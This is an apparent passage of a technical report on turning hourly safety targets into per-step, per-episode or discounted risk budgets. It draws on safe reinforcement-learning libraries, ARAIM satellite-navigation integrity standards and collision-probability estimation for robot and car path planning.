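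Many simulators stop an episode at its first violation. Dividing total violations by the hours the robot actually ran still gives a valid estimate of the hourly rate. At a true rate of 1 violation per hour and a planned length of one hour, 63.2% of episodes end in a violation, and the average running time is 0.632 hours. Dividing 0.632 violations by 0.632 hours gives the correct rate of 1 per hour, whereas dividing by the planned hour gives 0.632 per hour. Averaging the rates of separate episodes does not work here, because an episode that ends in a violation after one second has a rate of 3,600 per hour.

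Stopping at a violation distorts the estimate when risk varies over the task, because fewer episodes reach the later stages. If the robot had a hazard rate of 1 per hour on the way to the loading dock, only 43% of episodes would get there. A deployed robot that recovers from violations and continues would spend a larger share of its time at the dock than it did in training. The designer can correct for this by estimating a rate for each stage and weighting it by how long the stage lasts in real use.

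Published benchmark results can hide the effect. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms and tests them with a target of 25 costly steps per episode. Some of the algorithms stop an episode when its cost passes the limit, which, according to a footnote, is why some reported costs are exactly 25.00. An episode that reaches 25 after 100 steps has the same recorded cost as one that reaches it after 1,000, although its cost per hour is ten times higher.

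OmniSafe's code (2023) also records the average length of finished episodes, so a user can divide the average cost by it to get the cost per step. The log omits any episode still running when the program has collected enough data for an update, and long episodes are the most likely to be cut off. No episodes are lost if each lasts 1,000 steps and each update uses 20,000 steps.

### What the cost estimate should include after a time limit

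A time limit also affects how a policy learns about danger. Many algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the total future reward from each state, and safe reinforcement learning adds another critic for cost. The cost critic learns by comparing its estimate for one state with the cost of the next step plus its estimate for the state that follows. When an episode stops, the algorithm needs a rule for what value to use for the following state.

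*Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on a widely used interface for simulated tasks, separates two ways of stopping. Termination depends on the state, as when the robot finishes its job or breaks. Nothing follows it, so the future cost is zero. Truncation depends on the clock, and the task would have continued. The critic's training target is therefore

- c after a termination
- c + γV(s′) otherwise, including at a time limit

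where c is the cost of the step and V(s′) is the critic's estimate for the next state, s′.

If the algorithm also sets future cost to zero at a time limit, it ignores danger just beyond the limit. Pardo and colleagues give a small example with rewards. An agent can wait and receive no reward, or jump into a trap, gaining 1 for the jump but losing 1 at every later step. When the episode has a fixed end, the best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment. Similarly, when their hopping robot knew how much time was left, it threw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, though it would have fallen if the episode had continued. A cleaning robot trained this way could learn to drive at a wall as time runs out.

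Such behaviour is correct if the deadline is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues then recommend giving the policy the remaining time as an input. Without this input, two situations that differ only in the time left look identical, and the critic learns an inaccurate average of their values. In another of their examples, a car in a queue can wait, which has a 50% chance of moving it forward, or overtake, which has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a collision. The best choice depends on how much time remains to reach the exit.

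OmniSafe's code follows the rule for tasks that continue. It uses zero for the future cost after a termination and the critic's estimate after a time limit. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes fast GPU code for these calculations, makes the same distinction and warns against using the value of the next stored entry after a truncated episode. Programs store episodes one after another, so that entry belongs to a different episode.

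Terminations can also mislead the learner because they cancel all future costs. If minor violations are common, a crash that ends the episode can reduce the expected total cost. The designer can prevent this by making a crash cost more than all the minor violations that could otherwise follow.

If an algorithm uses the critic's estimate at a time limit, its cost estimate includes costs after T, so a budget of λT is too small. In an endless task with a constant hazard rate and γ equal to 1, the expected cost is infinite. Such algorithms therefore use a discount factor below 1, and the designer needs a budget calculated with the same factor.

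### Converting a frequency into a discounted budget

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, derived such a budget for two simulated tasks in which a robot collects bonuses while avoiding obstacles. Each dangerous step had a cost of 1, and they wanted at most 10% of steps to be dangerous. Let r be the permitted cost per step, here 0.1, and N the number of steps in an episode. If the costs fall evenly, every step has an expected cost of r, and the discounted total is

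d = r + rγ + rγ² + … + rγᴺ⁻¹ = r(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

Episodes had up to 1,000 steps and γ was 0.99, so γᴺ was about 0.00004 and was omitted. This gave a discounted budget of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Without discounting, the equivalent budget would be 100 dangerous steps per full-length episode.

An hourly target λ converts to r = λΔt, the permitted number of violation events per step. At 10⁻⁶ per hour and 20 decisions a second, r is 1.39×10⁻¹¹, and with γ at 0.99 the discounted budget is 1.39×10⁻⁹. The undiscounted budget for a ten-minute episode is 120 times larger than the discounted one.

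The factor of 120 can be explained by treating discounting as a random stopping time. If an episode ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, it reaches step t with probability γᵗ, which is the weight discounting gives to a cost at that step. The discounted cost of an endless task therefore equals the expected undiscounted cost of the same task with random stopping, which lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. With γ at 0.99, that is 100 steps, or five seconds, and a ten-minute episode is 120 times as long. In the one-hour cleaning job, the loading dock begins at step 60,000, where a cost has a weight of about 10⁻²⁶², so costs there have almost no effect on the discounted constraint even if the robot trains on full-length episodes.

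The formula relies heavily on costs being spread evenly over the episode. Suppose a designer permits 25 costly steps in a 1,000-step episode, so that r is 0.025 and the converted budget is 2.5. If all 25 come at the start, their discounted sum is about 22.2, nearly nine times the budget. If they all come at the end, it is about 0.001. When costs are discounted from the start of the episode, a budget of 2.5 allows only two costly steps at the beginning but lets the policy spend the last 633 steps in an unsafe condition.

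Ma and colleagues partly avoid this problem by applying the limit at later states as well as at the start. Their algorithm has a separate penalty weight for each state and trains on states from throughout past episodes. A long unsafe period late in the episode then breaks the limit when measured from the state where it begins. However, a burst of 25 costly steps anywhere also breaks the limit, even if the rest of the episode is safe, so the limit is stricter than the frequency it came from.

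In their tests, this strictness had a benefit. On one task, a standard algorithm that limits only the average cost met the 10% target, with 9.8% of steps dangerous, but 47 of 100 test episodes exceeded 10%. With their method, 6.1% of steps were dangerous and 8 episodes exceeded the limit, but the robot also collected less reward.

### Discounted and plain budgets in software

OmniSafe uses both kinds of budget, so the same number can mean different things in different algorithms. Its version of Sauté, a method that gives the policy its remaining budget as an extra input, converts the user's episode total with the formula above. A total of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes 2.5 when γ is 0.99. Once the policy has used up the budget, OmniSafe replaces the reward with a fixed value of zero or less.

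After each step the program subtracts any cost and divides what remains by γ, so an unused budget grows by about 1% per step. After 367 safe steps it has grown fortyfold, which is enough to cover a cost of 1 at every remaining step. The program restores the full budget after both truncation and termination. A deployed robot has no simulator resets during an eight-hour shift, so the designer has to decide when to restore its budget, or the policy will receive values that never occurred in training.

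The library's PPO-Lagrangian algorithm works differently. It subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward and adjusts the weight of that penalty, μ, after each batch of episodes. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* gives the update as

μ ← max(0, μ + η(J − d))

where η sets the speed of adjustment, J is the average cost and d is the limit. In the code, OmniSafe takes J from the plain episode totals, so the user can enter λT directly. Entering the converted 2.5 would make the limit ten times too strict. The opposite mistake is more dangerous: a limit of 25 on a discounted sum permits a cost at 25% of steps.

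Discounting still affects how PPO-Lagrangian learns. The cost critic has its own discount factor, which OmniSafe lets the user set anywhere from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 20 decisions a second, a violation one minute after the action that caused it is weighted by about 6×10⁻⁶. The violation would count towards the episode total and raise μ, but training would barely penalise the action that caused it.

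### Tasks that never end

For a robot that works indefinitely, neither the probability of a violation nor the expected total number of violations works as a limit. With any constant hazard rate λ above zero, the probability of no violation, exp(−λT), approaches zero as T grows, so a violation is certain eventually. At 10⁻⁶ per hour, the chance of going without a violation is 42% over a century and 0.02% over a thousand years. The expected number of violations, λT, grows without bound. The probability of ever having a violation stays below 1 only if the hazard rate falls fast enough for its integral over all time to be finite.

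An average-cost constraint avoids the difficulty by limiting the long-run cost per step. Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, define it as the expected total over a number of steps, divided by that number, as the number grows without limit. If each violation event costs 1, an hourly target becomes

(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_M)/M ≤ λΔt, in expectation, as M → ∞

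The designer does not have to choose an episode length or a discount factor, but a policy can still lower its average by spending extra time in safe states, as the hovering drone does.

A discounted budget is a poor substitute for this constraint. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) note in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that a limit on discounted cost does not necessarily enforce the corresponding long-run average. Under the earlier budget of 2.5, a policy could be safe for 368 steps and unsafe at every step after that. Its discounted cost would be just under 2.5, but its long-run average cost would be 1 per step instead of the intended 0.025.

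Algorithms for average-cost constraints come with mathematical guarantees about how much cost above the permitted average they build up while learning. For some problems, Aggarwal and colleagues prove that this total excess can be zero with an algorithm that estimates how the environment responds to each action. The proof requires that every policy eventually visits every state, so no policy can avoid an unsafe state forever. It also requires that some policy keeps the average cost below the limit by a margin.

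Later work uses a weaker condition, that some policy can get from any state to any other, leaving aside states that the system eventually leaves for good under every policy. A model in which a crash destroys the robot generally doesn't meet this condition unless it includes repair or replacement. For problems that meet it, Aggarwal and colleagues present an algorithm whose excess over M steps grows no faster than about M^(2/3). *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves the same growth rate for a class of problems with linear structure, where the best earlier bound was M^(3/4). Yu and colleagues lower the rate to about √M with an algorithm that runs in practical time, but only for problems with finitely many states and actions.

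Their method, like Sauté, gives the policy a running total that rises when its costs exceed the permitted average and falls when they stay below it. The penalty for further violations grows with this total, up to a fixed maximum per step. The algorithm plans in blocks of about √M steps, but it carries both the robot's state and the running total from one block to the next, so splitting the work into short pieces does not restore the budget.

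A bound of √M on the total excess means that the average excess per step shrinks as 1/√M, which is slow for a safety target. Suppose the total excess is exactly √M, although the proven bound is larger and grows with the number of states and actions. At 20 decisions a second and a target of one violation per hour, the average excess falls to the size of the target after about 5.2 billion steps, or eight years of operation. A target of 10⁻⁶ per hour would take a trillion times as long. An algorithm may do much better than its bound, but these guarantees cannot show that a controller meets an industrial target. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, which ran for 32,000 steps on a small artificial problem, the total excess grew more slowly than the number of steps.

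The totals in these guarantees also let safe periods cancel unsafe ones. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026), which covers episodic tasks, calls such a total soft violation and contrasts it with hard violation, which counts only the amounts over budget. If the budget is one event per episode and the policy alternates between none and two, soft violation stays near zero while hard violation grows by one every two episodes. An hourly target is an average, so soft violation matches it more closely. According to the paper, though, guarantees on either total "do not imply per-episode safety during learning". That matters little in a simulator, but a robot that learns among people could injure someone early on and still meet its average target later.

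## Satellite navigation: dividing an hourly risk among correlated samples

The budgets so far cover an hour or an episode, but a controller decides one step at a time. To set a limit for a single step, a designer has to divide the budget among steps that are mostly similar to the ones just before them, since a robot that is too close to a wall now was probably too close a moment ago. Aviation engineers have the same problem with satellite navigation. A receiver calculates the aircraft's position about once a second, but the rules limit the risk of a dangerous error per hour of flight or per landing approach.

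### What one sample may risk

A receiver cannot measure its own position error, so it calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should exceed only with a tiny probability. The crew can use the receiver for an operation only while the protection level is below that operation's alert limit, which is 35 metres vertically for one type of guided approach. The receiver also checks for faulty satellites by comparing positions calculated from different subsets of satellites, a technique called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Its successor, Advanced RAIM, can combine several satellite systems, such as GPS and Galileo, and two signal frequencies.

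The dangerous event is a loss of integrity, in which the position error exceeds its limit and the crew gets no warning within a permitted delay called the time-to-alert. This delay is 6 seconds on an approach and about 10 seconds en route. The permitted risk is 10⁻⁷ per hour en route and 2×10⁻⁷ per guided approach, which engineers treat as lasting 150 seconds. The reference algorithm for Advanced RAIM uses half the approach figure as its risk budget.

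Suppose the receiver takes one sample a second, or 3,600 an hour. If the errors in different samples are independent, each sample may carry a risk of 10⁻⁷/3,600, or about 2.8×10⁻¹¹. If a single error persists for the whole hour, either every sample is dangerous or none is, so each may carry the full 10⁻⁷.

Real errors fall somewhere between these extremes. Milner, Pervan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Integrity and Continuity over Time in Advanced RAIM*, describe an interval by its number of effective samples:

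N = (risk over the interval) / (risk at one instant)

The permitted risk at one instant is the budget divided by N. N is calculated separately for losses of integrity and for false alerts. False alerts need their own limit because a receiver could meet any integrity target by raising alarms constantly. Engineers call this requirement continuity, meaning that the system should not interrupt an operation unexpectedly.

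### Counting effective samples

*Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper limit on N that requires no knowledge of how the errors are correlated. An error counts only if it outlasts the time-to-alert, so it cannot fit between two checks that are one time-to-alert apart. If the position is acceptable at every such check, the whole interval is free of dangerous events. A 150-second approach with a 6-second time-to-alert needs 150/6 = 25 checks. An hour needs 360 if the time-to-alert is 10 seconds and 450 if it is 8. The probability of at least one bad check cannot exceed the sum of the checks' individual probabilities, so N is at most the number of checks. Calculating the position ten times a second instead of once does not change this limit.

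A receiver does not monitor the least likely combinations of satellite faults, so Blanch and colleagues subtract the full probability that one of them occurs during the interval and divide only the remainder by N. *Implementation of the Reference Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (She, Misovec and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings that six American and European groups used to cross-check their simulators. The groups set N to 25 for approaches and to either 1 or 450 en route, with the same values for integrity and false alerts. En route, unmonitored faults could account for up to 6×10⁻⁸ of the 10⁻⁷ budget. Dividing the remaining 4×10⁻⁸ by 450 gives 8.9×10⁻¹¹ for each instant.

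Researchers also estimate N by simulation. They usually model the errors as a first-order Gauss-Markov process, in which each error is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus new random noise. The correlation between two errors falls to 37% when they are τ seconds apart and to 5% at 3τ, where τ is the time constant of the process. Bang and Milner (2021), in *Integrity Risk Under Temporal Correlation for Horizontal ARAIM*, simulated hour-long histories of the position error and of the statistics that the receiver tests for faults, then compared the risk over the hour with the risk at one sample to get N. Using this N in the receiver reduced availability, the share of time in which the system meets its requirements, by up to about 1%.

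The number of effective samples depends heavily on what the receiver does after it detects a fault. In *ARAIM Temporal Correlation Effect on PHMI*, an excluded satellite can return to the position calculation immediately. The paper finds more than 1,700 effective samples from 100 million simulated error histories, far above the limit of 450, which counts only errors that outlast the time-to-alert.

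In *Sample Temporal Correlation Effect on PHMI*, Bang, Milner and Macabiau (2019) required the error to stay beyond its bound for the full time-to-alert and used a different exclusion rule. N dropped to about 0.9. N can fall below 1 because a brief error adds to the risk at one instant but not to the risk over the interval.

*Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (Joerger, Racelis and colleagues, 2021) uses an N of 360 for false alerts over an hour with a 10-second time-to-alert. A larger N raises the threshold at which the receiver declares a fault. For a single test with a false-alert budget of 5×10⁻⁷ per hour, the threshold would be 5.03 standard deviations if N were 1 and 6.06 if N were 360. The higher threshold lets larger faults go undetected, so the protection level has to increase too.

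### Why one sample was too optimistic

In 2019, the *Reference Airborne Algorithm Description Document* from the joint US-European WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup still effectively set N to 1, applying the whole hourly or per-approach integrity budget to a single instant. *Impact Analysis of Satellite Geometry Variation on ARAIM Integrity Risk* (2024) explains that if errors take much longer than the interval to change, the receiver in effect runs one test, however many samples it takes. But receivers also have faster errors, such as those from signals reflected off nearby surfaces, and earlier studies had found that the actual risk could be much higher than the single-test figure.

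*A simple and robust K-factor computation method for GNSS integrity needs* (Mimouni, Maliet and Antic, 2023) examines a similar assumption in an older standard for receivers that use corrections broadcast by satellite. The standard treats errors as identical within each 360-second interval and independent between intervals. The interval's length comes from the time scale of corrections for the upper atmosphere. An approach lasts 150 seconds, so it counts as one sample, while an hour counts as ten.

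Their objection follows from basic probability. Suppose an approach is safe only if the error is within the protection level at all 25 checks. The chance of that cannot exceed the chance that the error is within it at the first check. If the designer gives the first check the entire risk budget of 10⁻⁷, the risk over the approach is therefore at least 10⁻⁷, and it equals 10⁻⁷ only if all the errors are perfectly correlated. With independent errors it would be 2.5×10⁻⁶, or 25 times the target.

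Applied to a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the different assumptions give:

| Assumption about the errors | N per hour | Permitted risk at one instant |
|---|---|---|
| One error lasts the whole hour | 1 | 1×10⁻⁷ |
| Each error lasts 360 seconds | 10 | 1×10⁻⁸ |
| Independent every 10 seconds | 360 | 2.8×10⁻¹⁰ |
| Independent every second | 3,600 | 2.8×10⁻¹¹ |

Mimouni and colleagues recommend treating the checks as independent, with one check per time-to-alert. If the errors are Gaussian, any correlation can only reduce the chance that at least one check exceeds its bound, as mathematicians proved in the 1960s for one-dimensional errors. If the errors are not Gaussian, adding up each check's probability of exceeding its bound gives almost the same protection level, provided a Gaussian of known width overstates the chance of large errors.

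The safer assumption widens the protection levels only slightly. Going from 1 sample to 25 widens the vertical protection level from 5.33 to 5.88 standard deviations, about 10%, because the tails of a Gaussian distribution fall off steeply. En route, going from 10 samples to 360 widens the horizontal protection level by 9%.

Modelling the correlation more closely can give a higher, and therefore worse, protection level. Antic and Maliet had earlier helped to develop a method that finds a Gauss-Markov process at least as severe as the real errors. For errors with a time constant of 360 seconds, the method gives a protection level of 5.80 standard deviations on an approach, slightly better than the 5.88 from assuming independence. But if noise that changes at every sample makes up just 5% of the variance, the method gives 9.86, while assuming independence still gives 5.88.

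The 2019 result of about 0.9 partly supports the old assumption, since a receiver with the right exclusion rule may behave as if it had one sample. Showing this requires an analysis of the particular receiver, because slow errors alone do not guarantee it.

### Why the risk is not proportional to the interval

A designer might hope to avoid choosing an interval by quoting a risk per second and multiplying. Blanch and colleagues warn that this fails even for tiny probabilities because of edge effects: a dangerous condition may already exist when the interval begins. If satellite faults begin at a rate of R per hour and last D hours on average, the probability that a fault affects some part of an interval of length T is about

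R × D + R × T

The first term is the probability that a fault is present at the start, and the second is the probability that one begins later. Dividing the sum by R × D, the risk at one instant, gives 1 + T/D, which is the number of effective samples for the presence of a fault.

If a satellite has 10⁻⁵ faults per hour, each lasting an hour on average, the probability that a fault affects a 150-second approach is 1.04×10⁻⁵, and the probability for a one-hour flight is 2×10⁻⁵. The flight is 24 times as long, but its probability is only 1.92 times as high. Multiplying the approach figure by 24 would overestimate the hourly risk by a factor of 12.5, and dividing the hourly figure by 24 would underestimate the approach risk by the same factor. The Advanced RAIM algorithm therefore needs a fixed exposure window before it can calculate anything. Blanch and colleagues choose one hour for en-route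 flight and say that other choices may be acceptable.

Multiplying by N is also accurate only if every instant in the window is about equally risky. The receiver calculates the risk for the satellites in view at one moment and multiplies it by N, but a satellite may drop out of view seconds later when the aircraft banks. *Impact Analysis of Satellite Geometry Variation on ARAIM Integrity Risk* recalculated the risk for every moment of simulated approaches around the world. With all satellites working, this lowered average availability by less than 1 percentage point. But when one randomly chosen satellite dropped out for 30 seconds, 67% of the world failed the availability standard, compared with 13% under the usual method.

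### Testing an hour at a time

*Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026) describes the draft tests for Advanced RAIM receivers, which avoid estimating N by making each trial a full simulated hour. A trial fails if the error exceeds the protection level without being detected at any time in that hour, so the result already includes the effect of any correlation between errors within the hour.

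The simulated noise must still be correlated over a realistic length of time, and the test designers chose a time constant of 4 seconds as close to the worst case. It is short enough to give the receiver many nearly independent chances to fail in an hour. With a shorter time constant, the receiver could average away noise within the time-to-alert, which it could not do in a real aircraft.

Testing a risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour directly would take more than 300 million trials, or over 34,000 years of simulated flight. Nearly all the risk comes from satellite faults, so the tests make faults about 830 times as common and raise the permitted failure probability to 8.3×10⁻⁵ per trial. About 380,000 trials are then enough, with a threshold of 45 failures. A receiver at the limit would average about 32 failures and have a 1% chance of failing the test. One with twice the permitted risk would average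 about 63 and have a 1% chance of passing.

The older RAIM that airliners already use has the same mismatch between a limit per operation and a protection level per sample. Song, Milner and Macabiau (2024) say in *Impact of Temporal Correlation of Errors on GPS Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* that nobody had thoroughly studied RAIM's number of effective samples, and they propose new tests for it.

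### Applying the count to a learned controller

A robot with the ten-minute episodes from the first example has a budget of 1.67×10⁻⁷ per 12,000-step episode, or 1.39×10⁻¹¹ per step. This is the correct limit on the probability that a violation begins at a given step. It is an accurate limit on the probability that the robot is unsafe at that step only if unsafe steps occur independently.

If each violation lasts three seconds, or 60 steps, the episode has about 12,000/60 = 200 effective samples. The limit on the probability of being unsafe at a given step is then 8.3×10⁻¹⁰. A designer who divided by 12,000 would still meet the target, but would require a policy 60 times safer than necessary. Planners that add up collision probabilities along a robot's path can be too conservative for the same reason. Treating the whole episode as one sample would permit about 200 times the intended number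 of violations.

The time-to-alert argument also applies to robots, without a model of the policy. Suppose the robot may come too close to a person for up to half a second before it counts as a violation. Checks every half second cannot miss a violation, so a ten-minute episode has at most 1,200 effective samples, whatever the control frequency. The argument does not apply to collisions, which have no such grace period.

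A training episode normally starts in a safe state, so the term for conditions already present is zero. In operation, a ten-minute window from the middle of a shift may begin during a violation. If violations last three seconds, this raises the probability that the window contains one by only 0.5%, but if the unsafe condition is a failed sensor that typically stays broken for ten minutes, the probability doubles.

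The correlation models do not transfer to reinforcement learning. Receiver errors come from satellite clocks, the atmosphere and reflected signals, which engineers can measure and describe with a few time constants. But how long a robot stays in danger depends on its own actions. One policy may back away from a person immediately while another gets stuck in a corner beside them, and further training can turn the first into the second. There is also no reason to expect unsafe behaviour to follow a Gaussian distribution, so a designer cannot count on making a policy 25 times safer by widening a margin by 10%.

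The designer can instead estimate the average length of a violation from recorded episodes by dividing the number of unsafe steps by the number of times the robot entered an unsafe condition. The designer must repeat this whenever the policy changes. In simulation, counting violations over whole episodes is simpler, as the RAIM tests do with hours. Making rare hazards more common would save time here too, but only if the designer knows how often they occur in real use. A building's owner is unlikely to have such a rate for half-open glass doors, whereas satellite operators commit to fault rates for their satellites.

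## Robot paths: collision estimates that grow with the number of checks

Before a robot sets off, its motion planner can estimate the chance that it will hit something. Calculating this for a whole path at once is difficult, so most planners calculate the probability of overlap with an obstacle at a series of points along the path, called waypoints, and combine the results into an estimate for the path. These samples are correlated, as they are for a satellite receiver, but the planner has to combine them into a total rather than divide an hourly budget among them. The two usual ways of combining them give answers that depend heavily on how many points the planner checks.

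### Adding up the checks

The additive method sums the overlap probabilities p₁ to p_k at the k waypoints:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k

The multiplicative method treats the waypoints as independent. It multiplies the chances of being clear at each one and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k)

Suppose a robot takes two seconds to drive past a shelf, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the shelf sticks out into the robot's path. If the shelf does stick out, the robot overlaps with it for the whole two seconds. The overlap probability is 0.001 at every instant, and the collision probability for the whole pass is also 0.001.

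| Checks per second | Checks in two seconds | Sum | Product rule | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.181 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.865 | 0.001 |

The additive method's result of 2 cannot be a probability, but it is the correct expected number of costly steps per pass, where a costly step is a check in collision. At 1,000 checks a second, one pass in 1,000 has 2,000 checks in collision, which averages two per pass.

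Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, show that both estimates keep growing as waypoints are added. In their model the robot's position error is Gaussian, so every point on a path has an overlap probability of at least some small positive number ε. With k waypoints, the sum is at least kε, which tends to infinity as k grows, and the product rule gives at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to 1. The path's true collision probability stays the same. With enough waypoints, a planner using either method would therefore reject every path, even one through a nearly empty room.

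The errors are already large at ordinary numbers of waypoints. In one simulated test, the true collision probability was 1.01%, while the sum gave 22.7% and the product rule 20.4%. Some planners improve on the product rule by calculating each waypoint's collision probability given that the robot didn't collide at earlier ones. This method gave 2.0% in the same test, but it relies on a Gaussian approximation that can err in either direction. In another test, with about 72 waypoints, it underestimated the true probability of 0.66% as 0.59%, while the sum gave 12.3%.

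Janson and colleagues point out that overestimating the risk may do little harm. With Gaussian errors, reducing the chance of collision from 0.1% to 0.01% takes only about 20% more clearance. The harm is much greater if the extra clearance closes a gap, because the robot then has to find another route, and there may be none. In one of their simulated rooms, limits between 1% and 20% led to three different routes. The estimates are still useful for ranking paths, since a path with a higher sum is usually riskier, but they fail when a planner compares them with a fixed limit, as it must to meet an hourly target.

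Their own method simulates complete runs of the robot, including its steering corrections, and calculates the share that hit something. Each run with a collision counts once, however long the contact lasts, so more frequent checks no longer inflate the result. To avoid simulating huge numbers of safe runs, the method pushes the simulated robot towards the obstacles and then corrects for how unlikely each push was.

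Some dangers are nearly independent from one moment to the next. In *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023) contrast a pillar in an uncertain position with rocks falling from the roof of a mine. The pillar does not move, so the robot learns nothing new by checking the same spot twice. Whether a rock falls in one second barely affects whether one falls in the next, so the robot faces a fresh risk each second. Even for the rocks, the planner needs a probability per second, which an overlap probability at one instant does not provide.

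### Being in collision and entering it

Checking ten times as often leaves the probability of an overlap at each check unchanged, so the sum of these probabilities grows tenfold. But the probability that the robot is clear at one check and in collision at the next shrinks roughly in proportion to the time between checks. Ten times as many checks then each add about a tenth as much, and the total settles at a fixed value. *A PDE approach for the invariant measure of stochastic oscillators with hysteresis* (2026) gives the formal version, which is the probability that a quantity is below a level now and above it a moment later, divided by the length of that moment, in the limit as the moment shrinks to zero.

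The result is a rate of entering collision. It belongs to level-crossing theory, which studies how often a randomly varying quantity passes a given value. Consider a robot that drives along a wall with a planned clearance a. Let x be its sideways error towards the wall, so that a collision begins when x rises through a, and let v be the speed at which x is growing. Within a short time dt, a robot with speed v reaches the wall only if it is already within a distance v·dt of it. If p(x, v) is the joint probability density of the error and the speed, the probability of being in that narrow strip at that speed is v·dt·p(a, v) for each unit of speed. Adding up all speeds towards the wall and dividing by dt gives the entry rate:

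λ(t) = ∫ v·p(a, v) dv, for v from 0 to infinity

This is Rice's formula. Its unit is entries per second, so it is a true hazard rate, and multiplying by 3,600 converts it to entries per hour. The overlap probability is the chance that x exceeds a, which has no unit and does not involve v.

If the error is Gaussian with a mean of zero and its statistics do not change over time, the integral has a simple answer. With s_x and s_v as the standard deviations of the error and the speed,

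λ = s_v/(2π·s_x) × exp(−a²/(2s_x²))

Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the speed has a standard deviation of 5 cm per second, and the clearance is 30.9 cm. The overlap probability is 0.001, as with the shelf. The entry rate is 6.7×10⁻⁴ per second, or 2.4 per hour of driving along the wall. Dividing the overlap probability by the entry rate gives the average length of an overlap, about 1.5 seconds. If the robot swayed twice as fast over the same distances, it would enter twice as often, but each overlap would last half as long, so the overlap probability would still be 0.001.

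In this model, a clearance of about 62 cm would reduce the entry rate to 10⁻⁶ per hour. That clearance is more than six standard deviations, and few designers would have evidence that the error is still Gaussian that far out.

*Level Crossing Rate Bounds for Products of Independent Nonstationary Fading Processes* (2026) covers the case where the distribution changes over time. The rate of upward crossings minus the rate of downward crossings equals the flow of probability through the level, which is how fast the overlap probability is rising. When the overlap probability is steady, entries and exits occur at the same rate, but that rate could be one per second or one per year.

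The formula requires smooth motion, so that the robot has a definite speed. Some planning models add random noise directly to the position, as in Brownian motion, so a position that crosses a boundary once crosses it infinitely many times in quick succession. The chance of a first collision is still well defined, but the planner has to calculate it another way.

### A bound for cars

Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017), in *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, apply the entry rate to driver assistance. They want the probability of a collision within a period, such as the next three seconds. Integrating the overlap probability over that period gives a time instead of a probability. For the shelf, it would be 0.001 × 2 seconds = 0.002 seconds, the average time in contact per pass. They also note that the overlap probability at a given instant leaves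 out vehicles that have already entered and left the car's outline.

Their method draws a rectangle around the car and calculates the rate at which the other vehicle enters through each side, using that vehicle's probability density along the side and its inward speed. Adding the four rates and integrating over the period gives the expected number of entries. This number is an upper bound on the collision probability if the other vehicle starts outside the rectangle. If it might start inside, the bound must also include the probability that it does, just as the risk of a satellite fault includes faults already present at the start.

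To test the bound, they simulated 3 million trajectories of a vehicle starting 10 metres ahead and another 3 million of one starting ahead and to the right. The vehicles' accelerations varied randomly. About 64% of the first set and 74% of the second hit the car, and the calculated entry rate closely followed the simulated collision rate in both cases. The bound was nearly exact because a vehicle rarely entered the rectangle twice. In another simulation of 10 million eight-second trajectories, 4.5 million collided, and only 0.19% of these entered the rectangle again. The expected number of entries was therefore about 0.2% higher than the collision probability.

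The match was looser when Altendorfer and Wilkmann modelled the corners of the other vehicle, whose predicted positions are not quite Gaussian. In their tests, collisions also happen in about half of all runs or more. For a collision probability of one in ten million, the estimate would depend on the far tails of the predicted positions and speeds, which these tests barely cover. The bound would still hold for a robot that sways along a wall, but it would be less tight because the robot could enter several times.

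Calculating the rate at more times does not inflate the collision estimate, because each rate is multiplied by the time step. In one scenario, Altendorfer and Wilkmann cut the number of times from 120 to 13. They started from a rough estimate of the collision time, moved outwards in coarse steps until the rate was low, and added finer steps only where the rate switched between rising and falling. The integrated probability kept almost the same shape.

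### A collision rate with a hidden time step

Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, also integrate a collision rate over time. They designed their method for autonomous racing, where a car must decide within milliseconds whether it can overtake. It first calculates the overlap probability P(t) of the two cars at 24 moments over the next six seconds. It then converts each probability to a rate h(t) and uses the varying-rate formula, which treats collisions as a Poisson process, to get the total. The conversion is

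h(t) = P(t)/(1 − P(t))

They tested it on 446 overtakes from a Formula One video game. For each overtake, they drew 2,000 possible trajectories for the other car, checked each one for collisions at 128 points in time, and treated the share that collided as the true collision probability. Their estimates were off by 0.065 on average, compared with 0.135 for the next-best method and 0.450 for the product rule. The calculation took one millisecond.

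The conversion from P to h is the weak point. Weiss and Behl assume that a car that is still safe survives the next small step Δt with probability 1 − P(t). This is the product rule again, with an independent risk at every step. It gives a rate of −ln(1 − P)/Δt, or about P/Δt when P is small. Their formula for h has no Δt, so h has no unit of time, and its integral depends on the unit the program uses for t.

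For the shelf, P stays at 0.001 for two seconds. With time in seconds, the method gives a collision probability of 0.0020, twice the true value. With time in milliseconds it gives 0.865, the same as the product rule at 1,000 checks a second, and with time in minutes it gives 0.00003. Adding more calculation moments only makes the integral more accurate, so it does not change these answers. The method therefore removes the dependence on the number of checks, but it does so by implicitly fixing the time step at one second.

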